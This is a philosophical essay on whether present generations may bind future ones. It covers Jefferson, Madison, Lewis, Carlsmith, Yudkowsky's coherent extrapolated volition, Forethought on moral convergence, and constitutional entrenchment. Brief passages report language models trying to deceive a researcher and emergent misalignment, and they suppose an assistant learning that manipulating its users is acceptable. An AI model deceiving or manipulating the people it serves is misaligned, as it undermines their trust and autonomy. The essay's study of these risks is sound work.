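Jefferson took a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died, and imagined a society in which that many people were born every year and died at those ages. Half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. Since the number of adults would stay the same, half of the adults by then would be people who had been too young to have a say at the start. Jefferson concluded that no nation can validly take on a debt for longer than 19 years, and that every law and constitution expires after the same period.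 He wrote that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force, and not of right".

He anticipated the reply that the living can always repeal a law they dislike. In practice, he said, they often can't, because representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies, and bribery corrupts them. If a law expires automatically, the people who want to keep it have to win a vote.

Jefferson also wanted the French to write his limit on debt into their new constitution. But by his own rule, that constitution would expire around 1808, and the limit with it. He could answer that the limit is part of the law of nature, which holds whether or not anyone writes it down. That answer is consistent, but it means he denied one generation's authority over the next by appealing to a standard he applied to every generation.

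### What the living owe for what they inherit

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. The dead made improvements to it, such as draining marshes and building harbours. Madison thought that people who enjoy these improvements owe something for them, and can meet that obligation only by carrying out the wishes that came with them. He added that some debts are mainly for the benefit of posterity. A nation that borrows to repel an invasion spares its descendants the effects of conquest, and may need more than 19 years to repay the loan. He asked only that the burdens passed on not exceed the benefits, though he admitted that few of the burdens nations had inherited met this condition.

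Madison also thought the rule would do great damage. Most property rights depend on laws, so every 19 years there might be a violent struggle over who owned what, and land would lose value as the date approached. He preferred the usual doctrine that people who don't object to an established law have tacitly agreed to it. Without tacit agreement, he argued, even majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age after its adoption.

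But silence is good evidence of agreement only when objecting is easy. After the Council of Vienne, a Christian who did not object to the ban on usury may just have wanted to avoid a heresy trial. Madison's argument from benefits is better.

Pettigrew argues that anyone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice owes some weight to the preferences of whoever made it. In his example, Roshni's grandmother set aside painting and country walks to give Roshni a good education, and hoped, without ever saying so, that she would go to university. The grandmother has since died, and Roshni is leaning slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable for her to let her grandmother's wish tip the balance. The benefit has to be just, so parents who struggle to buy their daughter an unfair advantage over other children gain no such claim on her.

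Robert Nozick objected to a related principle by arguing that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment for it. His objection seems especially strong between generations, since nobody can refuse an inheritance before she is born. Pettigrew replies that Nozick's complaint is mainly about enforcement, and that nearly every political system short of anarchism enforces some duties of this sort. In any case, authority doesn't require enforcement. Roshni can owe her grandmother's wish serious thought even though nobody may force her to attend a lecture.

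A debt for benefits also has limits that Madison doesn't mention. Suppose a woman gave a town its hospital on condition that it treat only Christians. The townspeople may owe it to her to keep the hospital open and leave her name over the door. But they can't meet that obligation by turning away a sick Muslim, because the burden would fall on him rather than on them. Gratitude also gives them no reason to think she was right about whom to treat.

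Moral realists have a different reason to consider earlier people's values: those people may have known something we don't. Pettigrew rejects the view that values are like beliefs about what is really good, but he explains what follows from it. On that view, your own past values have little claim on you, because your present values presumably already reflect what you had learned by then. Roshni has more reason to consider her grandmother's values, because her grandmother had experience that Roshni never had. Earlier generations are more like the grandmother than like Roshni's younger self. For example, if a village has an old rule against building in a certain meadow, a newcomer should probably ask about floods before dismissing it. Once he knows how often the river rises, and why, the rule gives him no further evidence.

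### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Jefferson's remedy works for laws, which people can allow to expire, but not for an upbringing, because the adults who would decide whether to renew it are the people it produced.

C. S. Lewis feared what would happen if somebody perfected this kind of influence. In passages of *The Abolition of Man* that Carlsmith quotes, Lewis argues that whenever humanity gains power over nature, some people gain power over others, and earlier generations gain power over later ones. He imagines a generation, perhaps ten thousand years after Christ, that can give its descendants whatever values it likes. Those descendants might have wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than that generation because it would already have decided how they would use them. Even within that generation, a few hundred "conditioners" would make the decision for billions of people.

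Lewis accepts moral education when the teacher is bound by the same values he teaches. He compares a Roman father who believes it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country, and teaches his son to believe it, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. He compares a father who thinks this is nonsense, but teaches it because he finds it useful for his son to believe, to a man who keeps poultry.

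The distinction is good, but Lewis adds that only belief in objective values can keep rulers from being tyrants. Carlsmith points out that this is no evidence that such values exist. If they don't, a ruler who believes in them is no less a tyrant, and his false confidence will make the tyranny harder to notice. By Lewis's argument, every lesson parents taught would then be poultry-keeping, yet he says almost nothing about what they should do in that case.

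Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confuses changing people with affecting which people will exist. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants nothing but paperclips. You can divert it to a button that will create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and will be happy to be alive. If you do, you haven't enslaved Bob. Breaking into Alice's house while she slept and rewiring her to love joy would be very different. Knowing what Bob would choose doesn't make him less free either. Something was going to cause his values, and he wouldn't be any freer if it had been blind chance.

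Carlsmith seems right that influence differs from slavery, but his example is simpler than most real cases. He notes that parents, artists and preachers influence people who already exist, and that developers do something similar when they train AI systems by repeatedly altering them. In these cases he would ask whether the person consents, understands what she is agreeing to and is free to leave, and he thinks persuading her with arguments is very different from operating on her brain. Even creating people from nothing can be tyrannical. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The copies are as pleased to exist as Bob is, and nobody has rewired them. The dictator's plan still seems wrong, because one man has arranged a world in which nobody will ever want to contradict him. Lewis's worry about the few hundred conditioners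 is well founded here, whether or not there are objective values.

It doesn't follow that we should try to have no influence on later people's values. Those values will come from somewhere, and if we don't help shape them, chance, natural selection, and people less scrupulous than we are will. Carlsmith sees no reason to think that any of these is better in principle.

### Successors we cannot know

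Anyone who wants to do right by people in the distant future has to wonder what those people will consider a good life. It may seem that we can't owe them anything until we know.

Pettigrew found a version of this difficulty within a single life. In one example, he is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie. If he describes the outcomes only as adopting or not adopting, his weighted average favours adopting by 2 to 1. If he also specifies whether she turns out to be an introvert or an extrovert, it favours not adopting by 1 to 0, because he expects his wishes to change with what he learns about her. His remedy is to describe the outcomes in enough detail to cover everything any of his selves will ever care about. One person could perhaps attempt this for the next ten years, but nobody could do it for the year 3000, especially if Raz is right that some of what people will value then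 depends on practices that don't exist yet.

Some harms to future people are easier to foresee than their ideals. Poisoned groundwater, for example, is bad for almost any kind of life. We can therefore have duties to people whose ideals we can't guess, but these are mostly duties not to harm them. If we learned that they would center their lives on duels to the death, we probably wouldn't have a duty to help them duel. A duty to help people live well by their own ideals seems to weaken when those ideals look terrible to us, even if we are mistaken.

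Some reasons for preserving things don't depend on predicting anyone's tastes. A woman who loves an old oak wood won't want to fell it to make room for a slightly finer one, because she values this wood and not just the amount of beauty on the site. If everyone exchanged whatever they loved for something a little better, each exchange might look like a gain, but it seems something would be lost.

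This gives her a reason to protect the wood, but it doesn't obviously give one to people in the year 3000 who feel nothing for it. A better argument is that they can still cut the wood down if they want to, but they can't keep it if she has already felled it. She may also have to teach somebody to love it. Carlsmith notes, in discussing Lewis, that people who can't see the value of a thing won't make room for it.

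Preserving a moral rule in the same spirit is harder to defend because a rule, unlike the woman's wood, can be mistaken. A medieval theologian might have loved the ban on usury because it was old and his own, as she loves her wood, even if the ban was mistaken.

### The symmetry argument

According to a popular argument, we may not bind our successors because we don't accept that our ancestors may bind us. Part of its appeal is that it seems to require only consistency. Whether it works depends on why we refuse to be bound.

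The saver might say that the theologian of 1300 is dead and the money is hers, so his views about interest have no authority over her whether they are right or wrong. She then has to admit that her own views will have no authority over savers in 2700. Or she might say that he was wrong about interest. That doesn't imply that her own views will lack authority in 2700, because she doesn't think she is wrong. She can consistently reject his instructions as bad and still leave future savers instructions she believes are good.

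We can test why we object to being bound by earlier people by imagining an ancestor we agree with. Suppose the Romans had abolished slavery and made the law impossible to repeal, so that it still bound us today. Jefferson would have to call this force and not right, but most people would probably be grateful. If so, they don't object to being bound as such, and they can't use the simple symmetry argument.

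A more modest version of the argument depends on our being fallible, not on any equal right of generations to govern themselves. Romans with the power to make laws permanent would have been far more likely to entrench slavery than abolition, and they would have felt as sure of themselves as we do. If Williams is right, we too are probably doing something terrible without knowing it. Anyone who is relieved that the Romans couldn't entrench all their values, because some were wrong in ways they failed to see, should expect our successors to feel the same about ours. This is a strong reason not to make all our present values permanent, but it hardly counts against asking later people to consider them.

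Most of us grant the dead some authority. We carry out their wills, repay the national debts they left, and feel at least uneasy about turning a donor's hospital into flats. If we grant them that much, we can consistently claim as much from our successors, on the same terms. In Madison's view, what we can ask of them depends on what we leave them, so a generation that leaves more burdens than benefits can't ask for much.

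The same test applies to the Russian. If in middle age he would gladly let his wife hold him to a youthful vow to keep the estates in the family, then he objects to socialism rather than to being bound by his younger self.

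## Would people who knew more and reflected longer agree?

Someone who suspects that some of her values are mistaken has only her own values to judge them by, but she could ask what she would value if she knew more and reasoned better. Philosophers call this idealisation. It is the main attempt to reconcile the two views of present values. It keeps human values as the standard but allows their present form to be corrected.

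*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) defines one version of this view, idealizing subjectivism, which holds that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealisation. Moral realists reject the "because". They can agree that better-informed people would favour what is good, since such people would be better at recognising it, whereas idealizing subjectivists think that the fact that those people would favour something makes it good.

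Carlsmith gives several cases that make the view attractive. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot made by aliens, and it feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would lose interest if she realised that she only wanted to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. All three seem to be mistaken in some way, and idealisation explains how that is possible without appealing to moral facts outside their own minds. But only Alfred's mistake is just about how to get what he wants. For Betty and Harriet, we also need a way to decide which of their attitudes should overrule the others.

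In 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls popularized a method for doing this called reflective equilibrium. You begin with the moral judgements you feel sure of when you are calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you find less convincing, and you continue until all your principles and judgements fit together. Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it is fine to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. He has to give up one of these beliefs. Giovanni would give up the claim that there is no difference, but somebody else might decide that they should give the money away, and both would then be in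 equilibrium.

Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good depends on what an idealised version of that person would advise. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks what the idealised self would want for the actual person rather than for himself, because their needs may differ. For example, a woman who knew every plot might never want to read another novel, but she could still recommend one to a version of herself who didn't know them.

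### Coherent extrapolated volition

Lonnie's adviser advises only one person, but Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes idealising all of humanity at once. He was asking what goal to give a machine powerful enough to remake the world, and he didn't trust any programmer, himself included, to write its moral principles. He says that if he drew up a list of ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

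Yudkowsky argues for the proposal by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers build the machine first and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to become atheists would be as useless as their telling him to follow the Koran. But each side could advise the other to distrust its present opinions, to ask what it would want if it knew more and had grown up further alongside everyone else, and to put the same question to all of humanity. Yudkowsky decided to follow this advice himself.

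He distinguishes a person's decision from his *volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. For harder questions, the machine would model Fred's mind and predict how his wishes would change if he knew more and thought faster. For example, with another week to think, Fred might see that he doesn't need his elaborate system of ropes and sticks to get a banana.

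The machine would also work out what Fred would want if he were more the person he wished he were. Suppose he decides to murder Steve because he hates him, and invents the excuse that he is protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Fred's volition doesn't include the murder.

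Finally, people influence each other's values, so the machine would try to predict how those values would change as people grew up further together. It would also leave out any desires that people would want left out.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust the results:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If chance events give you a 30% probability of wanting a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana has spread.
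- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. You wouldn't want the banana if you got it, but you would complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain your volition to you as you are now. At a short distance, you would readily agree. At a medium distance, you would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, you would find it incomprehensible.

The machine combines people's volitions by looking for *coherence*, which means strong agreement among many people, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might cancel a weak, muddled one among 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think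 this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

He soon had second thoughts about building these rules into the machine. If every change required broad agreement, people might find it too hard to replace his design with a better one. He decided that the rules were part of one pleasant future that people might choose, and that the original design should mainly be used to work out what system people would want to replace it with.

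The machine does less where people don't converge. If the outcome depends on choices that humanity has yet to make, it keeps the options open and waits. If the predictions become too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, likewise has the machine act only as far as most existing people, once idealised, would predictably want the same things.

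People might also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of them remained selfish after reflection, they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule wouldn't harm the selfish majority. He won't forbid this in advance, since programmers who adjust the machine until they like its answer have in effect taken over the world. He would let the programmers refuse to start the machine, and he considers appointing a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted future and could only approve or reject it.

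Judging whether to accept a future the machine predicts would be extraordinarily difficult. Yudkowsky expects something about even a very good future to horrify us, just as interracial marriage would have horrified most abolitionists in 1800. A judge who rejected every future that shocked him would therefore reject good ones too, but there would be little point in having a judge who set aside his horror whenever the machine's predictions supported doing so.

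### Learning things in a different order

As Yudkowsky admits, the order of arguments can affect a person's values, and this is a problem for any method of idealisation. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. Suppose an altruist is going to read it and spend a year nursing dying patients. She may find the novel shallow if she does the nursing first, but find the patients tedious if she starts with the novel. She ends up with the same information either way, so there may be no single answer to what she would value if she knew all this.

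The best reply is to treat the disagreement between her possible selves as a range of possible answers. She can trust what nearly all of them would agree on, for example that nobody should poison the patients, and leave the rest open. This doesn't give her a complete answer, but she may never have had one.

However, somebody still has to decide which sequences to consider. If they include ones in which she joins a cult early on, her selves will agree on much less. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting designs might lead to different results, each best by its own criterion. He would be satisfied with any of them as long as it was a nice place to live. That is reasonable, but he has to judge what counts as a nice place independently of the result he reaches.

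### Who decides what counts as better reasoning?

If programmers write a machine's goal in a known part of its code, they can give the machine more knowledge and then check that the goal hasn't changed. Carlsmith points out that people have no such place to check. Their beliefs, habits and values are jumbled together, and idealisation is supposed to make them coherent. Subjectivists think the method of idealisation determines what someone's real values are, so they can't test it by asking whether it preserves those values or by comparing its results with an independent standard.

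This makes it hard to tell insight from brainwashing. After finishing the novel, the altruist will say it opened her eyes, while her present self would say it corrupted her. Similarly, people who regularly use a machine that produces intense bliss might come to regard this bliss as the highest good, and they may have discovered how good it is or simply be addicted.

One test would be to distrust any influence that could have persuaded someone of anything. This would rule out a pattern of lights that hypnotises her and allow the novel, which persuades her through its content. But it would also count against her love for her home town, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there.

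Full information is probably the most promising neutral standard. Carlsmith has some sympathy with the thought that someone who knows all the facts has no reason to put off deciding, because she has nothing left to learn. But Harriet could know every fact about her colleague and herself and still have to choose between her sadistic desire and her wish to be rid of it.

An idealiser can reply that people should start with the standards of reasoning they already trust and use them to improve those standards. Yudkowsky warns that you can't begin by asking what you would count as wisdom if you were wiser, because answering requires a definition of wisdom. You can instead ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and had longer to think, then use that definition in the next round. This seems right, and scientists improve their instruments in much the same way. But it doesn't make the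 starting point neutral. Someone who distrusts strong feelings and someone who regards them as their best evidence could each improve their methods for years and move further apart.

Some critics think that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise, because the only good reason would be to get closer to an independent truth. The philosopher Dale Dorsey replies that subjectivism itself requires idealisation, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. If he is right, subjectivists have their own reason to idealise, but they still need to say which form of idealisation to use.

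### Advice from a stranger

An idealised self may differ so much from the actual person that she has no reason to listen to it. Carlsmith thinks a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read human, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors in enormously complex patterns that compute something he can't explain to Carlsmith. He says it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith can create either this world or a field of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

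Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into the equivalent of a paperclip machine. He knows he would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same changes. But a man would also agree with the version of himself who has taken the murder pill if he took it too, and that gives him no reason to follow that version's advice.

Carlsmith answers that no hypothetical self has authority over you unless you give it some. You can listen to the selves you trust, but you still have to decide what kind of person to become. Yudkowsky's view is somewhat similar. He says that the machine's conclusions would have no moral authority and that he would have no obligation to adopt them. He could imagine handing the world over to a volition he didn't understand, but only for a reason he did understand, because "otherwise it is hard for me to remember why I care."

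This suggests that an adviser should bring people along in steps they can follow. But people who are free to dismiss advice whenever its source seems too strange will correct fewer of their mistakes. A Roman slave-owner might have found an abolitionist version of himself almost as strange as galaxy Joe. Yudkowsky's rule about cheesecake helps a little because it gives a stranger's warnings more weight than his proposals, so the Roman should at least have worried if every better-informed version of himself had begged him to stop.

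### Would everyone end up in the same place?

Even if each person could work out what she would value on reflection, people might still disagree. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether most people with power would come to hold the correct view of what makes the future good and act on it.

There is some reason to hope they would. People with very different outlooks already want health, wealth and control over their own lives. Much of their moral disagreement is about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia because they predict different consequences. Advanced AI advisers might correct many factual and logical mistakes, and might let each person simulate millions of years of reflection from many different starting points.

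But people may agree about health and wealth mainly because both are useful for almost anything. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can fund the same malaria clinic. Their views are like Alexander's trains, which share a track as far as West Oakland and then split up. If nobody is ill or poor any more, the two will have to decide what health and wealth are for. The first might want people to live in uniform bliss, with hardly any desires left. The second might think this is worse than the lives people have now.

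People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president reported a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Such agreement may not last once people no longer depend on each other's goodwill.

Forethought adds that people agree partly because they have done so little reflecting. Two walkers who leave the same spot in directions one degree apart will be only about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres, but about one and three-quarter miles apart after a hundred miles. This comparison assumes that they are crossing an open plain. In a steep valley, they might both end up at the river whichever way they set out. The question is whether anything in ethics would similarly lead people to the same conclusions as they reflect.

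If moral realism is true, reflection may have a correct endpoint, but people may not want to reach it. The correct moral view could be so far from what they care about that they learn it and carry on as before. Or, if moral beliefs always motivate people, they may avoid learning it. Forethought gives the example of someone choosing a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that after countless years of reflection she could no longer justify spending the money on him instead of a stranger, but she will probably buy the present anyway.

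If anti-realism is true, nothing outside people's own attitudes pushes their moral views to converge. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which of the countless possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brain or machine produce those experiences most efficiently. Forethought sees no reason why their shared human preferences should lead them to the same answers.

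It therefore questions the common idea that humans would agree with each other on reflection while aliens and AI systems would not. If something about the world leads minds to the same values, it should lead other kinds of mind to them too, and if nothing does, humans will probably end up with different values. This challenges Yudkowsky's view that all humans share a moral question that the paperclip machine doesn't.

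Forethought's argument depends on how much agreement people need. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, so even a small remaining disagreement could lose most of the possible value. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to begin with something like emergency first aid, and guessed that people's volitions would converge most on whatever was most obviously necessary. People could disagree forever about the best kind of happiness and still agree to prevent a plague. Idealisation is much more likely to produce agreement on a short list of things to avoid than on a plan for the galaxy.

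Wealth might make up for some of the disagreement if it led people to care more about doing good. Most people want only so much for themselves, so as they grow richer they may spend more of their money on ideals. But billionaires now own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. Forethought considers this weak evidence against the idea, but also points out that some selfish desires never run out, such as a desire to have more and more shrines to oneself.

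### What trade could rescue

Forethought puts more hope in trade between people who still disagree. For example, if Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob might start recycling in exchange for Annie no longer littering. Both would then think the world had improved, though neither had persuaded the other.

Trade works best when people want different things. One group might want a pleasant, recognisably human world in the Milky Way, while another wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the first group keeps this galaxy and the second takes the rest, both get nearly everything they want.

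Groups with different values can sometimes use the same resources to pursue both sets of goals. Suppose lovers of bliss and lovers of wisdom each control half of all resources. If they build separate societies, each group gets 50% of what it could have had with all the resources. If they instead build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and it is 90% as good by each group's standard as the society that group would have built with all the resources, each group gets 90%.

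Groups with more similar values may have less to gain from trading with each other. If two religions each want the whole universe to worship their own god, they can't easily build a temple that satisfies both. Each might get more from a deal with an environmentalist. Forethought thinks gains from trade are especially unlikely between groups that always want more resources and have very particular uses for them.

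Bargaining also creates opportunities for blackmail. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, he will probably wish she had never been able to bargain with him. If suffering is worse than happiness is good, carrying out only a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. Trade would also fail if a handful of people held all the power and none of them cared about the right things, or if a majority banned whatever a minority valued most.

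Trade also protects only those who have something to offer or someone to bargain for them. Chickens can't bargain, and people might design digital servants that never complain. A minority who cared about such beings could pay others to treat them well, but if nobody cared, no deal would include them.

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once estimated that if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments led him to raise the estimate to between 5% and 10%, so he still expects most of the possible value to go unrealised.

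### Do capable minds tend to discover "good"?

In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), two AI researchers, davidad and Gabriel, debate whether anything would lead different minds to agree about what is good. By a natural abstraction they mean roughly a concept that capable minds tend to find because it fits the world, not only because of how their makers or ancestors happened to think. Davidad uses the integral in mathematics as a comparison, since he would expect aliens to have developed mostly the same methods for calculating integrals as we have.

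Davidad thinks that "good" is a natural concept and that the best language models have recently grasped it. He used to worry that a machine could become brilliant at strategy without learning any morality. He still thinks this is possible, but now believes that the most efficient way for an AI system to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. Gabriel thinks that no human or machine has found a natural concept of good, and that moral judgement works only in narrow areas close to ordinary experience.

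Much of davidad's evidence comes from talking to the models. He says that someone with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model's moral sense fairly well in about two hours, and that question-and-answer tests don't capture this moral sense at all. He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow way misbehaves much more widely. He takes this as a sign that models can apply moral concepts to new situations.

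Gabriel answers that models give contradictory moral opinions depending on the wording of the question, and that they regularly try to deceive him. Davidad agrees about the deception. He says the models have grasped the concept but don't act on it reliably, as a student may understand calculus and still make mistakes in an exam. The distinction is fair, but it makes his claim harder to test, because he can attribute a model's bad behaviour to poor performance and its good behaviour to understanding.

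Gabriel also distrusts the conversations themselves. He thinks anyone who spends long enough with a source of opinions, such as a forum or a language model, gradually comes to share those opinions. If so, a thousand hours with the models might make davidad a worse judge of them. Davidad admits he would have stayed away from them if he had cared only about keeping his judgement sound.

Gabriel says that anyone who had discovered what good is should be able to settle practical questions such as abortion. Davidad answers that a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Gabriel objects that many people do attach moral weight to those early weeks, and that most babies couldn't survive without their parents either. The exchange does little to support the idea that capable minds would discover what good is, although two people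 can disagree about a hard case even if it has a correct answer.

Gabriel thinks that if ethics were like calculating integrals, we would already have an agreed definition of morality and standard solutions to whole classes of moral problems. Davidad replies that people could find the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that the rule of law and the right to life may be similar early successes. Gabriel says that even the right to life has so many qualifications that people clearly don't understand it.

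Neither has evidence that would settle the matter. Language models learn from human writing, and developers then train them to behave acceptably. If several models share a moral outlook, they may have learned it from us. Their agreement would suggest that human writing contains a fairly coherent idea of good, but not that a mind with a different history would arrive at the same idea. To test that, we would need to meet aliens or build a capable mind that had never read anything written by a human.

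Davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Gabriel would count widely accepted solutions to several of these dilemmas as progress, as long as people hadn't accepted them just because AI models persuaded them to. Davidad partly shares this concern and wants some people, preferably very moral ones in good mental health, to stay free of the models' influence so that they can help judge whatever idea of good emerges.

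## What should be fixed now, and what left open to revision?

Anyone who hopes that later people will improve on present values needs precautions like davidad's, because a society that leaves its values open to revision may lose something good, either through drift or because a faction takes control of the revision process. Fixing present values, however, may make a mistake permanent.

An invented example shows how much risk of capture is worth taking. Suppose that a society's present values have a 70% chance of being right. Its future will be worth 100 if people live by the right values and 20 if they live by wrong ones. If they fix their present values, their future is worth, on average,

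0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76.

If they keep arguing instead, there is a 90% chance that they will end up with the right values, as long as nobody captures the process. That is worth 92 on average. But there is also a probability d that a faction does capture it, which leaves a future worth only 10. Staying open is therefore worth

92(1 − d) + 10d = 92 − 82d.

Staying open is better than 76 only if d, the risk of capture, is below about 0.195. The society should therefore stay open if the risk is one in ten, and fix its values if it is one in four.

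The acceptable risk depends on the figures assumed. If people are only 50% sure of their present values, perhaps because they have read Williams on moral catastrophes, they should accept a risk of up to 39%. If they are 90% sure, revision can't improve on what they have. If the faction would create a future worth −100, the original society should stay open only when the risk is below about 8%. The risk also builds up over time, and at 1% a century it passes 19.5% after about 2,200 years. People who need only a few centuries to finish their argument might therefore do well to stay open until they finish and then fix their values.

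A society can fix some values and leave others open. With the same payoffs for a single value, fixing it is better if the chance that it is right is more than 0.9 − 1.025d, where d is the risk of capture. When that risk is 10%, the threshold is about 80%. A society that is 99% sure that torture is wrong should then fix that view, and leave open a view about inheritance that it is 70% sure of. But the small doubts that worried Williams add up, so a society that fixes enough values will probably entrench at least one mistake.

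These sums work only if somebody can say what the 100 points measure. If people score the future by the verdicts they accept today, their present values are certain to be right, and fixing them is worth 100. If "right" means whatever later people accept, revision can't fail, and even a faction scores 100 once it has taught everyone to agree with it. The 70% makes sense only if present verdicts can be wrong by a standard that people can't yet fully apply. A realist or an idealiser can use the calculation to decide how much risk to take, but not to choose which standard to use.

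### Constitutions

Constitution writers have long had to decide what to fix. Most make constitutions harder to change than ordinary laws, and some put a few clauses beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abandon the principle of human dignity. The Americans used the same device to protect slavery. Until 1808, no amendment could allow Congress to ban the import of slaves. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states, but the Civil War began before enough states had ratified it.

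Only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, the term Jefferson wanted, according to Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, which summarises a book by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of the 900 ever enacted have lasted a hundred years. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) describe ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and find that wars and other crises also destabilise them.

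Drafters can make a constitution more likely to last. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) identifies three features that help: flexibility, specificity and inclusion, which means giving many people a say. According to *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, people have to replace a constitution that is too rigid to adjust, whereas a flexible one can change through amendments or new interpretations by the courts. Norway's has lasted since 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton think its best feature is that it is easy to change. The US Constitution is older and much more rigid, which doesn't fit their theory, and they compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking.

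This is fairly good evidence that some openness helps a constitution survive, although countries that are already stable may also find it easier to agree on amendments. But a constitution can survive without keeping the values of the people who wrote it. Norway's constitution barred Jews from the country until Norwegians removed that clause in 1851. It lasted partly because people could remove values written into it, so its survival offers little reassurance to someone who wants to preserve a particular value.

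### Fixing how people decide

A society could also fix the procedures for revising values and leave the moral verdicts open. It might entrench free speech, regular elections and the right to emigrate, for instance, and let people argue about everything else. If such rules reduced the risk of capture from 25% to 10% in the invented example, the value of staying open would rise from 71.5 to 83.8, which would make it better than fixing present values instead of worse.

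In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says he thinks people have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". Robin Hanson quotes the passage in a review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. MacAskill's suggestions include protecting certain forms of free speech and creating international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market.

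In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes a related distinction about AI systems. He doesn't object to writing values down, but he thinks trouble begins when the written version stops changing in response to the process it governs. He gives three reasons why a closed version will fail: facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose; some values, such as liberty and equality, can't be ranked on a common scale; and powerful systems change the world in ways that alter what the words for values mean.

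His example of the last problem is consent. Suppose developers train an assistant to get its users' approval before it does anything important. Over the years, users grow attached to the assistant and start approving things they would once have refused. The assistant still has their consent in the sense the developers wrote down, but perhaps not in the sense that mattered. The developers didn't distinguish the two because no such assistant existed when they wrote the rule.

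Spizzirri argues that the known remedies for these problems undermine each other. Collecting more data about people's choices, for example, won't reveal consistent values if those choices express conflicting ones. He doesn't claim to have ruled out every remedy. He also thinks closed rules are often adequate for limited tools that people supervise.

The consent example is convincing, but it shows why openness isn't enough. If the assistant updated its idea of consent by observing what its users now accept, it would learn that manipulating them was fine. To avoid this, the developers would have to keep something fixed, such as a rule against cultivating people's trust to get their agreement. They would then be relying on a moral judgement as well as a procedure.

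### The long reflection

MacAskill's ideal is a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. He thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other stars. In the meantime, he favours political experiments and cultural diversity. Toby Ord also discusses the idea in *The Precipice*.

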